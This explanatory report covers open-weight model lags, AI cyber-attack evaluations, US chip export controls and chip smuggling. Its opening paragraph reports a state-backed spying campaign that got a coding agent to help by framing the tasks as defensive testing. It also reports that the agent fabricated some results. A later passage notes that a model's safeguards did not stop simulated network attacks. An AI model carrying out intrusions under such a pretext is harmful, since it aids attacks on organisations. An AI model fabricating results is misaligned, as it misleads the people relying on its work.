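A follower can also use the leader's model instead of copying it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the operators got Anthropic's coding agent to cooperate by presenting its tasks as defensive testing, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent fabricated some results, so people had to check them. But the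 operators had no lag, because they were using the leader's current product.

### Measuring how far behind followers are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a score on a common index and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December 2026 its lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

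Other estimates use different measures. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. *How far behind are open models* (2026) covers 17 benchmarks and measures the time from when a closed model crosses a given score to when an open model does.

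Two of the estimates cover only cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks. One is from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The other is from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), in which Lee and Barry tracked Epoch AI's cyber index.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
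|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months (6 for American models) |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
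| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

The most revealing result in the table is that lags are shorter on public tests than on private ones. Developers can train on a public test's questions, deliberately or because they are all over the internet, which inflates their models' scores. This suggests that the lags on public tests are somewhat too short. Private tests may instead make open models look further behind than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly, and OpenAI had access to the material on at least one private mathematics test.

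An average can also hide a serious weakness. Nathan Lambert, who has developed open models at the research institute Ai2, bet in the newsletter Interconnects that a popular index misrepresented the frontier, and he doubted that open models were closer to it than ever. He expected them to stay close in coding, where they have plenty of public material to learn from.

The estimates differ on whether open models are further behind in cyber than in general ability. Epoch AI's indexes show a longer lag in cyber. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the reverse when it tested GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to an American model's from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to one's from February 2026. The estimates also differ on the trend. AISI measured cyber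 lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed, whereas *How far behind are open models* reports a gap that has grown since January 2025.

Differences in test scores measure an AI lead less reliably than the number of months a follower is behind. Abiri supports the claim that leads vanish quickly by citing a score gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But scores bunch together near the top of any test that has become easy, so a gap like that can close even when the leader is pulling further ahead on harder problems.

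All of these lags measure how long open models took to match a past frontier. Nobody can yet measure how long open models will take to match today's frontier. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, it scored 337, while the leading closed model scored 368. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

### What Kimi K3 could do

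The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before its weights were released. Their assessment, CAISI (2026), found that K3 lagged behind the most cyber-capable models at turning software flaws into working attacks. One test used 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved it, while the most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

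The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody gives it a way in and tells it to.

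K3 was therefore far behind on average but already dangerous to a badly protected business. The comparison has limits. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers get less help from them. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's overall cyber rating is also based on the browser test alone.

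Newer open-weight models soon followed K3. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. This test differs from the one K3 failed but covers the same kind of work. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model had matched an Anthropic model from June on three better-protected simulated networks. AISI judged that the gap had broadly held, while the models anyone can download had become more skilled.

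### From test scores to military use

Cyber tests come closest to measuring a military capability, because the model performs the same task in the test as it would in the field. But real targets have people defending them, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that works in this market, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because an attacker uses a full system with software tools and some freedom to act. If so, a follower with a slightly older model and better tools might do more damage than a general index would suggest.

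The general indexes mostly measure the wrong thing for surveillance and targeting. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that a narrow model tuned on military data can do a specific military task better than a much larger general one. They criticise rules that use training compute as a sign of danger, such as a 2023 US order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A tank detector trained in an hour falls far below that threshold. Their argument is weaker for cyber operations, where large general models have since carried out complex attacks themselves.

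How much a lag of some months matters also depends on the task. Accuracy at spotting a vehicle in a clear photograph has a ceiling, and a follower that reaches it performs as well as the leader. Breaking into a defended network is a contest, and Pilz and colleagues note that in contests even a small edge can bring a very large advantage. A defender whose model is six months ahead may find and fix vulnerabilities before the attacker's model can exploit them. This works only if the defender installs the fixes, and the Firefox attacks exploited the delay before users received them.

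The lag also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a follower can run, which depends on price as well as chips. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a single long attempt on its simulated network would cost about $85 with a leading closed model from late 2025 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's weaker V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with the closed model, an attacker could try the weaker model on about 70 networks. That is a good use of the money if some of them are badly defended, but not if the attacker has a single well-guarded target.

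## How the US chip controls work

Chips are the layer of AI most like uranium, because officials can count them and have few companies to watch. A server holding eight H100s, the AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, weighs about 130 kilograms and costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

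A control on chips still has to define which chips it covers. BIS has revised its rules repeatedly since 2022, often because a company had found a chip, a country or a contract that they did not restrict.

### Scoring a chip

US rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

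TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. The last term, b, is the length of the numbers in bits. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by b cancels most of that advantage.

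An H100 performs 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it runs half as fast, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. When a chip's TPP varies with bit length, as it does for Nvidia's newest chips, the highest value counts.

The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published specifications. The published speeds already count multiplications and additions separately, so TPP is speed times bits. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, does not affect the score.

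| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | 8 | 4,992 | 2,039 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H20 (made for China) | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 (an H100 with better memory) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| B300 (2025, Blackwell generation) | about 14,000 | 4 | about 56,000 | 8,000 |

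### From the H800 to the H20

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to send China any chip with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which chips exchange data, and it matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips. The A100 met both conditions, though its TPP was only just high enough.

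The controls covered only chips that met both the total processing performance (TPP) and interconnect thresholds, so Nvidia needed to change only one of the two. It cut the interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 was legal to sell there even though it did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 and had more than three times the threshold TPP. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, with software that made up for the slower links.

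BIS closed this gap a year later. The October 2023 rule replaced the interconnect test that Nvidia had designed its chips around with a test of performance density, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could get around the TPP limit by combining many small, efficient chips that each fell below it. The new thresholds come in two bands, according to Export Compliance Daily.

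| Band | A chip falls in it if |
|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP is at least 4,800; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The rule banned the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which it designed closely around the rule's limits. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its die area is 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore falls outside both halves of the lower band.

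Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed to only 15% of the H100's, but the chip fetches data from memory about a fifth faster. Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed. When a finished model writes an answer, however, the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, so TPP greatly understated how useful the H20 was for running models.

### Machines, memory and foreign factories

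Chip controls would not work for long if China could easily make the same chips, so the October 2022 rule also restricted equipment for Chinese plants that make advanced chips. BIS (2022) announced that "U.S. persons" would also need a licence for specific activities that support the development or production of certain chips in China. An American engineer who serviced machines at an advanced Chinese plant without a licence could therefore break the law even if they exported nothing.

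BIS revised the equipment rules in October 2023 and tightened them again in December 2024. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence for controlled goods, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The Netherlands and Japan, home to the main foreign makers of this equipment, have their own controls.

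The December 2024 changes also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the limit applies only to memory sold separately. Memory already packaged with a processor counts as part of the chip, which officials judge by its TPP and density. For some months, a Chinese company could therefore buy an H20 containing modern memory that it was not allowed to buy separately.

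Most of these goods never enter the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the US government needs a legal basis for controlling goods made abroad. One basis is the share of American parts, described earlier. The more powerful one is the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule covers even a chip with no American parts that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese designer. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the same approach to more chipmaking equipment.

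A foundry, meaning a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know who an order is really for. In 2024 investigators found TSMC-made silicon in an AI processor from Huawei, which is on the Entity List and had apparently obtained the silicon through a TSMC customer. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They can show this, for instance, if the designer is on an approved list or if a trusted packager confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

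### Counting chips by country

By the end of 2024 the rules covered China fairly thoroughly and much of the rest of the world lightly. A company could ship chips to a third country, where somebody might send them on or rent them out. In its last week, the Biden administration responded by publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could have bought chips with few limits, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have been denied licences. All other countries, including India, Israel and Switzerland, would have had a cap on the chips they could buy.

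The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equalled about 49,900 H100s, which news reports rounded to 50,000 chips. A country that bought only B300s would have reached the cap at about 14,000. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the cap, and data-centre companies could get larger allowances by meeting security standards.

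The caps never took effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies, who disliked being placed in the second tier. The administration promised a replacement without saying what it would contain. The rule had also restated some older guidance, and exporters could not tell how much of that guidance still applied.

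### The H20 ban and the H200 sale

Meanwhile, the administration tightened and then loosened its controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, which addressed the weakness in TPP that the H20 had exposed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the company said that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed a deal under which the government would take 15% of the revenue.

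In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules. Allowing H200 sales cut that ratio to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 rule. Foreign buyers could also get about twice as much TPP per dollar as before.

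The January 2026 rule put this decision into regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, and the B300 exceeds both. AMD's rival MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the TPP limit to fit an existing product.

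BIS also wrote the rule to keep Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared, so a new chip designed to score 20,999 would not qualify. Even if it did, shipments to China are capped at half of a product's US shipments, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero.

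The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The independent laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

The laboratory must test the chips in the United States, which gives the government a way to collect the 25% charge that Trump had announced. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, an objection critics had raised to the H20 deal. But a chip made in Taiwan and tested in America is imported first, and in January 2026 the president imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, exempting those that stay in American data centres.

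Beijing was cautious about buying the chips. Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and had discouraged firms from ordering the chip. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that the H200 was not permitted, and that the government had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s. China's leaders want their companies to have good chips now, but they also want a domestic industry, which needs customers. They therefore have reasons to limit purchases of Nvidia chips, which some American officials hoped would keep China dependent on the company.

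### Chips that never enter China

Under the January rule, a Chinese company could apply for H200s in Shanghai and get a case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial. BIS issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms on 31 May 2026. The licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by opening an office abroad.

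But that subsidiary could still rent computing power. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. When BIS issued these opinions, few people thought of rented computing as a strategic resource.

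BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the agency filed on 16 November, narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if they know that it will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The main provisions are these:

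- **Threshold.** "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that operate as a single network.
- **Later changes.** A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one.
- **Five countries.** Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
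- **Exemption.** The data-centre control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers.

Officials will review data-centre applications case by case. In the same document, the administration formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era system of country licences, and added five countries to its own system. It also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

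Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 214 B300s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s for the final training run of V3, its main model of late 2024. With 760 such chips, the same run would take about five months. The rule therefore lets a Chinese company rent enough computing to reproduce a good model from two years ago, but far too little to train a leading one. A company might also rent from several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold, although the slow links between them would make it hard to train one large model across them.

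China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two were friendly but left the dispute over chips unresolved. The rule's details may change, since BIS is taking public comments until January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be key issues.

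### What a threshold can separate

A TPP threshold sorts chips by speed quite well. A laboratory can check a chip's score, and a customs officer can look up its model number. Speed is also a fair guide to which chips are useful for large-scale training. But TPP does not show what the buyer will use a chip for, because the same H200 can help a hospital read scans or a weapons laboratory simulate a warhead.

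Speed also does not reliably separate consumer goods from strategic ones. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the control threshold of 4,800. After October 2023, Nvidia sold Chinese gamers a slightly slower version, the 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The difference is unlikely to have mattered militarily. BIS exempts slower chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, but that test depends partly on how the seller advertises the chip.

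A limit on each chip also doesn't account for how many chips a buyer has. Seven H20s have more TPP than one H200 and nearly six times its memory bandwidth, though they cost more to connect and power. The Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule both try to address this by adding up TPP across a country or a data centre.

A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve, without anyone deciding that it should. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the ratio of the best chip's speed to a fixed threshold grows elevenfold in five years, which strengthens the industry's case for raising the threshold. When officials do raise it, as they did for the H200, they allow the sale of chips that they had considered too dangerous to sell a few years before.

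To distinguish between buyers, BIS has to add conditions about use, which are much harder to check than a chip's performance score. An H200 licence requires the exporter to certify that the sale does not break the rules on military users. The exemption for recommender systems works only if somebody can tell what a rented chip is doing, but the chips that rank videos during the day could train a language model overnight. BIS cannot watch every data centre, so it requires operators and chip sellers to investigate their customers, including who ultimately owns them.

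## How restricted chips and computing still reach barred users

Chinese companies have obtained restricted computing power in three main ways. They have received chips that smugglers diverted through third countries, bought chips abroad through foreign subsidiaries, and rented time on chips in other companies' data centres. Only smuggling was clearly illegal throughout. Researchers have put far more work into measuring smuggling than the other two, so the published totals understate how much American computing power Chinese companies can use.

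### Diversion through third countries

US re-export rules cover a foreign dealer who sends restricted chips on to China without a licence, but enforcing them abroad is slow. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS can fine a foreign dealer on its own authority, whereas a criminal case requires an indictment and an extradition. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are liable for a reseller's conduct only if they know that it intends to divert the chips. However, they may not avoid finding out, and they must ask questions when there is a "red flag", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs.

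Two cases account for most of the alleged volume. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the American server maker Super Micro, alleging that a front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and that most of these went on to China. The indictment gives a firm figure only for shipments in April and May 2025, which it puts at $510 million. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but this gap does not show where the other chips went.

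Public records also show many small cases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company data, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each, or roughly the price of one good AI server. The group counted only chips named in the records, so it missed any that senders had described as something else.

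### How many chips smugglers moved

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The estimate considers both diversion from legitimate supply chains and resale in China, because every smuggled chip goes through both stages.

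To estimate the supply of smuggled chips, Epoch AI added up allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The total was about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nine-tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI then lowered this figure to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment has a much larger effect. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the trade, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

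For the Chinese side, the model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and the model assumes there were 38 to 150 in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Including chips that bypass dealers, the median estimate is 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, diversion | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
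| Epoch AI, resale | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two models, and it acknowledges in its report that averaging makes extreme results rarer. The combined lower bound is therefore higher than either model's own. But the two models rely on some of the same press reports, so if those reports are misleading, both models will be wrong in the same direction.

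In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The report's figures imply that legal imports and China's own factories supplied the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, so the smuggled share of China's compute would be about a fifth at the estimate's lower bound and well over half at its upper bound.

An older estimate covers only 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At that median, smuggling supplied about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year. Epoch AI's 2024 figure is similar, and its 2025 figure is three times its 2024 figure in H100-equivalents, partly because smugglers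 had moved to newer chips. The agreement on 2024 is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took the design of its resale model and several of the model's numbers from CNAS.

Customs records provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on reporters or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because China does not ban the sale of these chips.

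Part of the gap may have innocent causes. When a Malaysian-made server is sold through Hong Kong, Malaysia can record it as an export to Hong Kong while the importing country records it as an import from Malaysia. Some servers also contain no restricted chips. If the whole $3.2 billion had been spent on servers like those in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, it would have bought roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, so Epoch AI may already have counted some of these chips.

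Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, and its customs officers have intercepted some shipments. They seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure that October. Together, the two seizures were worth about US$25 million, less than 1% of the two-year gap in the trade figures.

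In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of anyone diverting the company's AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone. He also believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. This wording is close to the legal test for a seller's liability, and it does not address whether Nvidia should have asked more questions.

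### Subsidiaries and rented compute

Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies were in a legal grey area for about a year, from May 2025, when the Trump administration decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, until 31 May 2026, when BIS issued guidance on subsidiaries. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad during that time, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

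If that is right, subsidiaries may have bought about as many chips as smugglers moved. But it is one unnamed person's guess, and there is no public register of who owns AI chips abroad to check it against. The guidance applies only to future sales, so data centres may keep using the chips they already have, and suppliers may keep servicing them.

Renting chips was generally legal until BIS's rule of November 2026, as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the finished models home. Checking for missing chips would not have exposed this plan, because the chips stayed in the data centres. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry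 was looking into the Journal's story.

Epoch AI left rented compute out of its smuggling estimate, and the total amount of rented compute remains unknown. Cloud companies have the raw data because they record each customer's chip-hours for billing, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But each company has only its own records, so a customer that uses several providers will look small to all of them.

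### How officials check

BIS has little money for this work. Its budget was $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favour methods that exporters or private auditors can carry out, although the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

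| Method | What it can detect | What the checker takes on trust | Cost to exporters and owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Shipments whose papers do not match the licence, buyer or destination | The papers are genuine | Low; software can do much of the reading |
| Customer checks | Hidden owners and links to barred companies, before the sale | Company records are accurate and the buyer will not resell | Moderate; staff and screening services |
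| On-site inspections | Chips missing from a named site | The machines on show are real, and the inspector knows what should be there | High; travel, labour and access to the site |
| Video inspections | The same, from a distance | The picture is live and unaltered | Lower, once a site has cameras |
| Return requests | A chosen chip that its owner cannot produce within a day or two | The chip that arrives is the one requested | Low for each chip; shipping and a short interruption |
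| Location checks by signal delay | A running chip that cannot show it is near a trusted server | The chip's digital identity and the server are secure | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers |

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case deceived inspectors about which servers were in the building. Asking a data centre to return chips for inspection saves the inspector the journey and adds little to the centre's routine work, because operators already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s, they replaced about 0.45% each year because of faults.

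The location check is probably the cheapest method relative to how many chips it can cover. A trusted server sends a running chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds cannot have come from more than 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres and therefore not in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost twice as far away.

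A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Skilled owners might also distort the timings or take over one of the servers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest treating a failed check as a warning and following up with a video call or a visit. The method also misses chips in transit or in a warehouse, since a chip must be running to reply. Engineers have tested a rough version on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing one.

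Even a perfect location check would catch only diverted chips. It would miss a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia, or owns one through a subsidiary, because the chip is where it should be. To find those users, officials need customer checks and audits of cloud companies' records. Software can help identify what a customer is doing. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari cautions that researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

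### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of chip tracking compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips, meaning a way to reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be a signal-based location check, but the department could also accept periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. This would be a serious weakness if the department chose only audits.

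The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. It already offers customers Fleet Intelligence, software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but installation is voluntary and a smuggler's customer would have no reason to install it.

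On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. It would require businesses to track their chips, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Some of its language comes from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The tracking rules are not yet law, and the House had not voted on the text when it was released. They have a good chance of passing because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year.

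### What the leaks cost the buyer

Critics see the leaks as proof that the controls have failed, and they are right if the aim was to deny barred users the chips. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is too few to train a frontier model, but enough for a laboratory to do smaller military work, such as training a target detector or running simulations.

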